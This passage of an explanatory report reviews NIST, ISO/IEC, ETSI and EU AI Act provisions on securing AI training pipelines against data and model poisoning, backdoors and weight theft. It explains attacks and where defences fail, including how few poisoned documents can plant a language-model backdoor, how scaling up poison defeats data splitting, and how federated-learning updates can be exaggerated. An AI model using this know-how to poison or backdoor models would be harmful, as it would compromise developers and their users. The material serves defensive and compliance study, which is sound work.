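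Numerical limits can also go out of date quickly. Suppose that in 2023 NIST had told developers to keep poison below 0.1% of their training data. Two years later, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.00016% of a model's training data, so meeting the limit would have given developers little assurance of safety.

The argument is weaker for basic precautions, which hardly depend on the latest research. A company could truthfully report having a process for leaked keys and still fail to cancel one, as LiteLLM did. If the rule were that staff must cancel a leaked key within 24 hours, an auditor could check whether the company had followed it. Rules about who may change a checkpoint, or about verifying its hash before training resumes, could be equally specific.

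Voluntary guidance can also affect how regulators judge companies later. KPMG, a consultancy, expects that regulators may use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. Regulators would have to decide how much care was enough, because neither framework specifies it.

NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, has more specific requirements, and the Cyber AI Profile lists the relevant ones beside each outcome. For GV.SC-01, these are a supply chain strategy, a supply chain plan, and supply chain controls and processes. NIST copied these references from an existing table for ordinary computer systems, so they do not mention training data. The agency is writing separate overlays to adapt the controls to AI.

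## NIST's security controls for training pipelines

Two other NIST publications give instructions rather than goals. One lists good practices for the people who develop a model, and the other catalogues safeguards for the systems they work on.

### Development practices for AI models

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework sets out practices that make software safer, such as reviewing code and limiting who can change it. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) extended the framework to AI models in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, as required by an executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still builds on the document, which it numbers SP 800-218A.

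It covers collecting data, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, but not running the finished system. Each task has a suggested priority of high, medium or low, and most come from the software framework. These six are new:

| Task | Priority | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| PW.3.1 | High | Check data for poisoning, tampering, bias and homogeneity before using it |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Record where the data came from, and which data has no known origin |
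| PW.3.3 | Medium | Include adversarial samples in the training and testing data |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protect the data from unauthorised access and changes |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protect the weights and configuration settings in the same way |
| PO.5.3 | High | Monitor development systems for suspicious activity |

For PW.3.1, Booth and colleagues suggest methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and advise developers to consider having a person look at the data. These methods would catch crude poison such as gibberish, but they are much weaker against poison that reads like ordinary writing.

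When poisoned data is that hard to detect, knowing who supplied it may be more useful than inspecting it. PW.3.1 recommends verifying provenance, but only "when known", and keeping provenance records is a separate task, PW.3.2, with a lower priority. Under PW.3.2, a developer could use a dataset from an anonymous uploader, as the K2-Horizon team apparently did, if the developer recorded that the origin was unknown. That record would not stop an attack, but investigators would know which data to examine first.

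The advice on weights is stricter. Developers should store them separately from the training data, monitor them continuously for changes and give each person or program only the access it needs. Booth and colleagues list encryption, hashes, signatures, approval by several people and machines with no network connection as further protections. Under a related task, PS.1.1, developers should allow only indirect access to weights and should consider preventing all human access.

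With indirect access, a researcher could ask a program to test a checkpoint or resume training from it, but could not copy or edit the file. Anonymous accusers alleged that ByteDance's intern hid code in colleagues' checkpoints, which this restriction would have made much harder. The restriction would also slow down researchers who need to examine a model that isn't learning properly. The training job must still read and write the weights, so an attacker who takes over the job's account can get around the restriction.

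Under PS.3.2, developers should record the provenance of every model release, including the software libraries and pipelines that produced it. But they need only "consider" disclosing the source of the training data, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may never learn where that data came from.

Some of the document's priorities are questionable. It gives a low priority to the task that covers safer file formats, although malicious model files are a known threat and switching to safetensors usually takes little effort. Having developers scan every model for backdoors is a high priority, even though no scanner can reliably find them in large language models.

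Booth and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software methods work less well on weights, which don't exist until training is finished. They advise developers to document whatever the secure practices don't cover. They also say their document is "not a checklist", and that it describes what to do rather than how. NIST was considering adding a column of examples to show how.

The document applies only to generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", a US government term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. It does not cover a factory's model for predicting breakdowns, for example, although the factory could still use the tasks it describes.

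### SP 800-53 and its baselines

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls for all kinds of computer systems. It sorts the controls into 20 families, including access control (AC), configuration management (CM), system and information integrity (SI) and supply chain risk management (SR). AC-6 is the sixth control in the access control family. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens or adds to a control, so SI-10(5) is the fifth enhancement of SI-10.

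Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, RA-5 requires vulnerability scans but lets the organisation choose how often to run them. This makes the controls easier to audit than the outcomes in NIST's risk frameworks, because the auditor can compare what the organisation wrote with what it did.

Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* offers three starting sets, called baselines. The organisation first rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do: low, moderate or high. The worst of the three ratings decides the baseline:

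$$\text{impact level}=\max(\text{confidentiality},\ \text{integrity},\ \text{availability})$$

A factory might decide that stolen sensor readings would do little harm but altered ones could stop production. If it rated confidentiality and availability low and integrity moderate, it would use the moderate baseline.

The organisation then tailors the baseline by adding, removing or adjusting controls, and records its reasons. US federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them must choose a minimum set of controls from SP 800-53. Other organisations can use the catalogue voluntarily.

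The baselines leave out many controls, including SR-4 on provenance and SI-10(5) on trusted sources of data. They also do not account for insiders or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers, often working for a government, who stay hidden in a network for a long time). AI developers often face both, and NIST says organisations facing either are likely to need additional controls.

An overlay does some of this tailoring once for a whole group of organisations. It can add or remove controls, fill in values that the controls leave blank, and explain how a control applies to a particular technology. NIST already has one for industrial control systems, such as those that run power plants.

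### The overlay project

NIST started work on overlays for AI after participants in a workshop on its Cyber AI Profile asked for more practical guidance. In August 2025, it released a concept paper that proposed five use cases for the overlays: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers (NIST, 2025).

Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, explained the method the following month:

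1. Choose a use case.
2. Assess its AI-specific risks.
3. Choose controls for those risks and adapt them.
4. Compare the result with the controls the organisation already has.

NIST's illustrative example, model poisoning, lists 11 possible controls, among them least privilege, integrity checks and system monitoring. Ten are already in the moderate baseline, so an organisation with that baseline would gain only SC-32, which separates the parts of a system from one another. The overlay would be useful mainly if it explained how to apply the other ten to weights and training data, but the example's column for this contains only a general definition of tailoring.

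In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first overlay and a plan for five reports:

- **NISTIR 8605:** overview and method
- **NISTIR 8605A:** using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- **NISTIR 8605B:** adapting and using generative AI
- **NISTIR 8605C:** security controls for AI developers
- **NISTIR 8605D:** using single agents and groups of agents

The project is behind schedule. NIST hoped to release a public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In the outline, it rescheduled the drafts of NISTIR 8605 and 8605A for April to June 2026 and planned final versions of all the reports for 2027, if resources allow. On 2 December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the outline.

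On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) project COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems) to comply with an executive order. It did not change the earlier documents.

Companies that train their own large models are waiting mainly for 8605C, which has no date of its own. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and to draft guidance on model misuse. The page marks this plan "resources pending". Developers can do some of the mapping themselves. For protecting weights, the access limits in PS.1.3 correspond to AC-6, encryption in storage to SC-28 and hashes to SI-7.

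The January outline has draft AI guidance for 11 controls and enhancements, and lists another 48 by name only. NIST did not change the requirement in any of the 11. It filled in a blank in only one, RA-5, by suggesting scans when a system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The rest of the guidance is explanation, much of it phrased as things to "consider".

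An auditor would therefore check almost the same requirements as before. But NIST meant the outline only to illustrate the level of detail, and it invited suggestions for entirely new controls.

### A maintenance model with altered data

One of the outline's two use cases is predictive maintenance. A model reads sensor data, predicts which machines will fail and orders repairs. The company then retrains the model on what actually needed fixing.

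Suppose that a company monitors its pumps this way and orders a repair when the estimated chance of failure exceeds 30%. Its records contain 1,000 cases of strong vibration, 400 of which ended in failure, so the model learns a risk of 40%. An attacker then changes the readings for 250 of the pumps that failed, so that their vibration looks normal. Among the strong-vibration cases that remain, the failure rate is

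$$\frac{400-250}{1{,}000-250}=20\%$$

After retraining, the model stops ordering repairs for strongly vibrating pumps. A test on other records altered in the same way would not reveal the problem.

These five controls are relevant. (NIST writes their numbers with an extra zero in the outline.)

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | AI guidance in the outline? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Draft text |
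| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Draft text |
| SR-04, provenance | No | Listed only |
| SI-07, integrity of software, firmware and information | Yes | Listed only |
| SI-10(05), trusted sources and approved formats | No | Listed only |

How well they work depends on where the attacker changed the data. The easiest case to defend against is a break-in to the company's storage. Under AC-06, the draft guidance suggests separate identities for training pipelines, the services that run the model and the monitoring agents, with each service account limited to specific datasets, models and computing resources. The account that retrains the model could then read the sensor archive but not write to it, as with Cursor's stolen storage key, so stealing the account's password would not be enough to change the readings.

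Separate identities also help investigators. If every program uses the same account, investigators can't tell from the logs which program to examine when the data has been changed.

SI-07 could detect the change itself. The company would hash each file of readings on arrival, keep the hashes out of the attacker's reach and check the files against them before retraining. Engineers sometimes have good reason to correct readings, such as when a sensor was badly calibrated, so the company would also need a way to approve a correction and record a new hash. The outline includes no advice on any of this.

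An attacker could instead leave the archive alone and change the script that prepares the readings for training, perhaps to halve some vibration values. Every stored file would still match its hash. CM-02 is more useful here because it requires the company to maintain an approved description of its system's setup. The draft guidance extends this description to machine learning libraries, data and pipeline settings, and the model's configuration. Comparing the script with the approved version would expose the change, and the company could restore the old script. A hash check would also expose the change if SI-07 covered the script as well as the data.

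The hardest case is tampering with the sensors or with the device that collects their readings. The false readings would arrive from the usual source in the usual format. SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, would block an unknown device but not a compromised one that the company trusts. SI-07 would not detect the false readings, because they would already be in the data when it was first hashed.

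SR-04 could help the company recover, because a record of which device produced each reading and which models were trained on it would let the company remove the suspect readings and retrain the affected models. But the outline doesn't specify what the record should contain for sensor data. The company could apply PW.3.2 from SP 800-218A, although that document was not written for predictive models.

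The company's repair records might be its best chance of noticing false sensor readings. A mechanic who replaces a badly worn bearing might wonder why the sensor had reported normal vibration, and 250 such cases would be a striking pattern. Automatically comparing the repair records with the sensor readings before each retraining would be a sensible check. The company would have to think of this check itself, but it could count towards SA-15(01), whose draft guidance in the outline says models should meet the organisation's own quality measures before deployment.

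Another control with draft guidance, SI-04(02), does mention poisoning. The guidance describes automated tools that track all activity involving the training data and identify attempts to subvert the model, but NIST doesn't name any. Software can detect an unusual login or a mass edit much more easily than it can tell that a plausible reading is false.

Two of the five controls in the table have draft text, and they cover accounts and configuration, which IT departments already understand well. The outline only lists the other three, which deal more directly with whether the data is genuine, an area where companies need more help.

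### Is the moderate baseline really in place?

In the outline, NIST assumes that AI systems have a moderate impact level and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short and focused on what is different about AI. NIST plans to revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

NIST warns that small businesses and local governments may not have the staff or money that its baselines require. An overlay built on the moderate baseline could therefore be the wrong place for them to start.

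Larger companies may formally adopt the baseline without applying it to their training clusters. Pillitteri and Vassilev note in their slides that organisations do not apply every control to every part of a system. A company could therefore truthfully report that it uses the moderate baseline even if its researchers share one account on the cluster.

A moderate rating is also too low for some systems. The company should probably rate integrity as high if a failed pump could flood a mine or stop a hospital's water supply. The high baseline adds automatic alerts and responses when a file fails its integrity check, as well as protection against tampering with equipment. The outline lists the automatic response, SI-07(05), as a candidate for the overlay.

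NIST could keep the assumption but name the few baseline controls that the overlay depends on most, and tell organisations to check those first on their training machines. For the pump company, these would include AC-6, CM-2 and SI-7. The list would add perhaps a page to the overlay, and a small company could start with it even if it never implemented the full baseline.

### Is theft less serious during training?

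The outline also suggests that data theft may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. The reason it gives is that ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent theft at that stage. This confuses two parts of risk:

$$\text{risk}=\text{likelihood}\times\text{impact}$$

Good IT security makes theft less likely. It does not reduce the damage if a thief succeeds anyway.

The assumption appears under SC-07(10), the control on preventing data from leaving a system, which the outline applies only to deployment and maintenance. This is partly reasonable, because once a model is in use, outsiders can extract information by sending it many queries, and a firewall that blocks file transfers will not stop them. NIST may mean that AI-specific protection is less necessary before deployment. The data stolen from a pump model might also not be worth much.

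But training machines hold the complete dataset, the code and every checkpoint, while a customer of the finished model can usually only send it queries. An intruder at Fireworks AI reached unfinished weights, and the theft of Cursor's training records led to a malware attack on its users. Even the pump company's attacker might start by stealing sensor data to work out which readings to change.

The assumption is also hard to reconcile with SP 800-218A, which gives high priority to protecting weights during development, although the two documents do not strictly contradict each other because they cover different kinds of model. For a frontier model, theft of the weights during training could be among the worst outcomes, and RAND, a US research organisation, has designed a set of security levels around that danger. If NIST carries the assumption over from the predictive overlay to 8605C, it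 will give AI developers the wrong advice.

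## ISO and ETSI standards for AI security

NIST leaves organisations to judge how well they follow its advice, but a customer buying a model may want an independent assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards that outside auditors can check a company against, along with guidance on meeting them. ETSI, a European standards body, has published its own requirements for AI security.

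| Document | Subject | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Managing information security | Certifiable management system standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI | Certifiable management system standard |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing risks from AI | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems | Guidance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | Baseline requirements |

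ISO sells its standards, and the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001 cost 225 Swiss francs. ETSI's are free.

### From scope to certificate

A management system is the policies, roles and processes that an organisation uses to reach its objectives. ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the world's first management system standard for AI. The standard applies across a whole organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

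Suppose that a company fine-tunes an open model to summarise contracts and sells it to law firms. To get certified, it would work through the seven clauses of requirements that ISO/IEC (2023) set out:

1. **Context (clause 4).** The company decides which parts of its business the system will cover, and writes this scope down.
2. **Leadership (clause 5).** Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
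3. **Planning (clause 6).** It assesses its risks, such as a supplier's dataset being poisoned, and chooses controls for them. It also assesses how its AI could affect people and society.
4. **Support (clause 7).** It provides the money, skills and documents that the plan needs.
5. **Operation (clause 8).** It carries out the plan and keeps its risk assessments up to date.
6. **Performance evaluation (clause 9).** It measures the results and audits itself, and its top managers review the findings.
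7. **Improvement (clause 10).** It corrects any failure to meet a requirement and removes the cause.

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls that companies choose from under clause 6, according to the training company RiskProfs. A company can leave some out and add its own, but it has to explain its choices in a statement of applicability. Two certified companies can therefore have different controls, and a customer has to read a supplier's statement to find out which ones it uses. The software company SAP publishes its statement.

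The scope matters even more, because if it covers only part of a company, the word "organization" throughout the standard means only that part. The contract company could therefore certify the team that serves its customers and leave out the cluster where it trains the model.

An outside auditor then checks the system. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* notes that the standard does not cover certification arrangements. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an audit firm's guide, describes the usual process. The auditor first reviews the documents, including the statement of applicability, and later checks that the company follows them. Preparation and audits take about eight months. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit after each of the first two years.

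Large AI companies already have such certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. A certificate for Bedrock does not cover how those developers trained their models. Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025.

In March 2026, the European standards organisation CEN adopted the text of ISO/IEC (2023) without changes. The standards bodies of 34 countries had to make it a national standard by September, but companies there still do not have to follow it.

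### ISO/IEC 42001's controls on data and suppliers

Five of the 38 controls concern data. Schellman's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024) gives their wording, which is short and general. The right-hand column shows how the contract company might meet each one.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A.7.2, data for development | Define, document and implement processes for managing data | Rules on who may change a dataset |
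| A.7.3, acquisition | Document how it obtains and selects data | A register of every dataset, its seller and the reason for buying it |
| A.7.4, quality | Set quality requirements and ensure that the data meets them | No more than 1% of the sample summaries may contain errors |
| A.7.5, provenance | Define a process for recording provenance throughout the life of the data and the system | A log of who created, changed and passed on each dataset |
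| A.7.6, preparation | Document its methods of preparing data and its criteria for choosing them | Written rules for removing names and duplicates |

The weakness is easiest to see in A.7.4. ISO/IEC define data quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements in a specific context. If somebody poisons ten of the contract company's 10,000 examples, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. The dataset could easily stay below the 1% limit, and the company would have met the control.

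Schellman suggests, only as an example, that companies ask whether their quality checks look for poisoning. The standard's own guidance on data quality is brief and includes no way to detect malicious changes, according to *Development-time threats*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange, a free AI security guide by an open community of specialists. The guidance on provenance is also brief and refers readers to another standard, ISO/IEC 5181.

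IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that organisations must allocate responsibilities among the third parties in their AI supply chain. For example, the contract company would have to settle who checks a purchased dataset and who tells customers about a break-in. Even without a fixed deadline, this would be useful because a customer would know whom to call when intruders get into a supplier's systems.

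ISO/IEC 42001 relies on ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, for most of the protection of computers and passwords. The two have the same clause numbers and much of the same text, so a company can run them as one system. But ISO/IEC 27001 does not explicitly cover the environment where developers build models. OWASP AI Exchange considers it adequate if the company adds its training data, weights and technical documents to its list of protected assets. A company that omits them could hold a valid certificate even if all its staff can open its model checkpoints.

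Some older controls also need rethinking for AI. ISO/IEC 27002, which explains the security controls in more depth, tells companies to separate development systems from the production systems that serve customers. In ordinary software, the sensitive data is usually in production, and developers test with made-up data. But AI developers need real data for training, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends further divisions inside the development environment. For example, the engineers who train a model might be allowed to read the prepared data but not change it.

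ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management method for AI. It can help companies carry out the risk assessment required by ISO/IEC 42001, which deliberately does not specify a method. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so companies are not certified against it.

### ISO/IEC 27090's guide to attacks

ISO/IEC 27090 explains how an attacker poisons a model, which neither of the certifiable standards does. ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026 for organisations of any size that develop or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). It too is guidance, so a company can choose how much of it to follow.

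The standard covers at least a dozen threats, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on a specialist website. Each gets about a page of advice, which describes the attack, discusses its consequences and explains how to detect and mitigate it. These are the main ones:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model | The training pipeline |
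| Model stealing | Takes the model, and perhaps its training data | The training pipeline or the finished model |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | The finished model |
| Model inversion | Infers sensitive training data from the model's answers | The finished model |
| Evasion | Crafts inputs that the model misjudges | The finished model |
| Prompt injection | Slips malicious instructions into what the model reads | The finished model |

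Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they threaten. Someone responsible for one part of a pipeline, such as checkpoint storage, could therefore look up the attacks on weights without reading about malicious prompts. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. A separate clause discusses how mitigations interact, which matters because one defence can undermine another. For example, adversarial training sometimes makes a backdoor harder to notice.

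According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the project contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, so readers can get a fair idea of the standard's advice from the project's own material without buying the standard. The project's entry on data poisoning follows a pattern similar to the standard's, although the standard's final wording may differ.

The entry describes an attacker who breaks into a database and labels pictures of houses as fighter planes, so that an autonomous missile attacks houses. A good set of test pictures might expose this, but ordinary tests will probably miss it if the attacker mislabels only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors. The possible consequences range from missed fraud to unsafe decisions and legal liability.

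OWASP AI Exchange suggests detecting attacks with hashes, searches for unusual examples, and Reject on Negative Impact, which measures how each example affects the model's performance. This last method suits attacks that make a model worse in general, but not backdoors.

One mitigation the guide suggests is adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. This advice looks out of date for backdoors in language models, because Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one even when the clean data grew more than twentyfold.

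Another suggestion is to split the training data at random, train a separate model on each part and ignore any model that disagrees with the others. Splitting a dataset with 250 poisoned documents into five parts might well stop the attack, because each part would get about 50 and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. But an attacker could publish 1,250 documents instead, and then all five models would learn the same backdoor and none would stand out. The developer would also have to run five models, each trained on a fifth of the data.

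The guide describes selective amnesia, a method for removing backdoors from a trained model. The owner first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and any backdoor, and then retrains it on the task. The method needs as little as 0.1% of the original amount of training data and doesn't require knowing the trigger. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than retraining from scratch. The MNIST result is weak evidence for language models, which have far more to relearn.

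### Federated learning

ISO/IEC 27090 also has an annex on federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one model without pooling their data. OWASP AI Exchange breaks it into four steps. A central server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on their own data, the participants send back their results, and the server combines them. If $\Delta_k$ is the change that participant $k$ wants to make to the weights, a simple version of the last step is

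$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

where $K$ is the number of participants. Suppose that 100 hospitals train a model together and an attacker controls one of them. An attacker who wants to shift the weights by $\Delta^*$ can send $100\,\Delta^*$. Dividing by 100 cancels the exaggeration, so the full change goes into the shared model.

If the server refuses updates larger than $c$, no participant can move the weights by more than $c/K$ in one round. An attacker can still push in the same direction for many rounds or take over more hospitals.

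If the server can check each hospital's update, a dishonest operator could use the updates to reconstruct patients' data. Participants may therefore want to encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the total, but this would make it much harder to detect which hospital sent an exaggerated update. The hospitals have to decide whether the server or the other hospitals pose the greater risk.

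### Accidents and insiders

ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. It argues that the standard largely disregards insider threats and accidents such as design flaws and bugs. In June, before publication, the same site's *AI security standard 27090* made a similar complaint about the final draft. It also acknowledged that a field that changes daily is hard to standardise when an ISO standard takes three years or more to develop.

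The gap on insiders is serious for training pipelines because employees have the best access to data and weights. The clearest public case of sabotage, at ByteDance, involved an intern. Accidents can also let attackers in, as in LiteLLM's second break-in, which began when somebody published a key by mistake.

A company that used ISO/IEC 27090 alone to list its threats could easily leave out its own staff. This gap is partly defensible. ISO says in its summary of the standard that established cybersecurity practices remain essential, and ISO/IEC 27001 already deals with staff and access rights. Many controls, such as limits on who can write to checkpoints, also work against both insiders and outsiders.

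### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223, 2025) contains requirements for AI systems and the organisations behind them. It grew out of the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it also draws on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

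ETSI first issued the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. After national standards bodies voted on it, ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025 and published it that month. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* gives the publication date as 15 January 2026, which may be when ETSI announced it. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

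*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) remains voluntary, and the entry for it from EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no underlying EU directive or regulation. European standards bodies are drafting a separate cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems, *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards).

EN 304 223 has 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal, and 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. These provisions matter most for training:

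| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document where it came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time |
| Data checks | Check and clean the data, and do so again when revising the model after user feedback | |
| Weights and training data | Apply "proportionate protections" if they could be confidential | |
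| Training environment | Keep it separate and give people only the access they need | |
| Released model files | Publish hashes so that others can verify them | |
| Other developers' models | Repeat the evaluations before using them | |
| Testing | Test every model for security before release | Use independent testers |
| Recovery | Write, test and maintain a recovery plan | Be able to restore a known good state |

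Most provisions apply to one or more of three groups. Developers create or adapt models, system operators build them into their own systems and maintain them, and data custodians control data access and integrity. The contract company is a developer, even though it started from somebody else's model, and is also a system operator if it runs the service. A law firm that installed the model on its own servers would be a system operator too. The standard is not meant for academics whose systems are never used outside the laboratory.

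The requirement to document public data is one of the most sensible in these standards. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it asks them to keep records that will help if someone reports an attack. Recording the date the data was collected is as important as recording its web address, because the content at an address can change, as in the expired-domain attack.

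Such records need little storage. If each entry took 150 bytes, a list of the 7.75 billion web documents that the K2-Horizon team scored would fill about 1.2 terabytes, roughly one and a half times the size of the finished model. ETSI does not ask for a hash of each document, which would add about a fifth to that total and show exactly which version the developer had collected.

The provision on weights is much vaguer because ETSI does not define "proportionate". It also ties the requirement to confidentiality. K2-Horizon's developers publish their weights, so they would have to rely on the more general provisions on access and asset management to stop anyone altering the weights during training.

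ETSI requires organisations to have tools for authenticating their assets, but it does not specifically instruct customers to compare the published hashes before loading a model. An attacker who takes over a developer's website could replace both the model file and its hash, and ETSI does not require a signature, which would help expose the replacement.

Repeating a supplier's evaluations can reveal exaggerated scores or a damaged file, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor. ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after organisations apply their controls.

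A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system meets the standard. A customer could learn more about a particular model from this assessment than from a management system audit. An assessor can check whether the hashes exist and match the files, and whether the records of training data include web addresses and dates.

### What a certificate is worth

The main objection to certificates is that an auditor examines how a company works, while a customer needs to know whether the model is safe. The standard's definitions support this objection, since ISO/IEC define conformity as "fulfilment of a requirement" and note that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume.

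The contract company could pass a properly conducted audit even if its dataset contained ten poisoned examples that gave the model a backdoor. The company would have logged who supplied the examples, kept the error rate under the limit, and had someone sign the risk assessment.

Defenders of certification reply that audits make a company name the people responsible and keep records. This is a real benefit. Fireworks AI took about a month to report that an intruder had reached customers' datasets and unfinished weights. A company with a complete list of its datasets and good access logs should be able to determine sooner what an intruder reached.

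Audits can sometimes prevent an attack as well. Cancelling LiteLLM's leaked key was just the kind of unfinished task that an auditor looks for. But the key was exposed for 136 days before the attacker used it. An audit that takes place once a year, on a random date, would fall within that period with a probability of

$$\frac{136}{365}\approx 37\%$$

Auditors check a sample of the tasks on a company's list, so the auditor would then have to select that one. A weekly reminder to whoever was responsible for the key would have been more reliable and much cheaper. The best argument for certification is that preparing for an audit might lead a company to set up such reminders.

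There seems to be no published comparison of security incidents at certified and uncertified AI developers, so nobody can say how much difference certification makes. The effect would be hard to measure, since careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. Companies also pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors some reason to be lenient.

A certificate is decent evidence that a company has assigned responsibilities and keeps records, but very weak evidence that any particular model is clean. A law firm considering the contract company's model should first ask whether the certificate covers the cluster where the company trained it. It should then read the statement of applicability to see whether the company left out the controls on provenance or suppliers. It should also ask which backdoor tests the company ran on the version it is selling, because neither document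 includes this information.

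## Legal duties in the European Union and security levels for frontier models

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act mentions data poisoning by name, and a breach can bring a fine.

### High-risk systems

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, their technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). A company that fine-tunes an open model on past job applications and sells the result to employers therefore has to consider attacks on the open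 model as well as on its own data. NIST uses "model poisoning" more narrowly, for direct changes to the weights.

"Where appropriate" leaves a lot to the company's judgement. A firm that wrote all its training examples itself could argue that it needs few checks for poisoning, but that argument would be hard to make for a dataset from an anonymous uploader. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a web page whose summary has no legal force, adds only that solutions should fit the system's risks and context. The article sets no test for backdoors or acceptable attack success rate.

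Robustness is a separate duty from cybersecurity and mostly concerns accidents. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which produces images that look different from those its model was trained on. The model may perform worse even though nobody has attacked it. The cybersecurity duty would apply if someone had altered the training images.

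Article 10 covers data governance. The company must document how it collected its data and where the data came from, look for biases and gaps, and make sure the data is relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. The article does not mention poisoning, and a dataset with ten poisoned applications could probably meet both its quality criteria and ISO's. The duty to record the data's origins is more useful for security than those criteria.

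None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before many of the duties would have started. *Article 15*, a page on an independent website about the Act, gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

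| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an online compliance guide, gives the penalty for breaching Article 15 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two:

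$$\text{maximum fine}=\max(€15\text{ million},\ 0.03\times\text{annual turnover})$$

The percentage takes over at a turnover of €500 million. Small companies face the lower of the two amounts instead.

### The missing standard

The EU usually uses harmonised standards to tell companies how they can meet legal requirements. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ETSI's EN 304 223 does not have this status.

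The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity duty, prEN 18282, is still a draft as far as public records show. iTeh Standards dates the draft to May 2026, and the German standards body DIN took comments until 15 July (DIN, 2026). The published scope of *prEN 18282* repeats the law's phrase "where appropriate", so the standard will help only if its detailed clauses are firmer.

European standards normally need a formal vote after the comment period. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, announced an exception to speed up their AI standards. A draft that the national bodies approve during the comment period can skip the vote, and the committee deals with comments in the next version. The first edition could therefore contain weaknesses that were already reported during the comment period.

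### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means roughly that they could do harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate of the number is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

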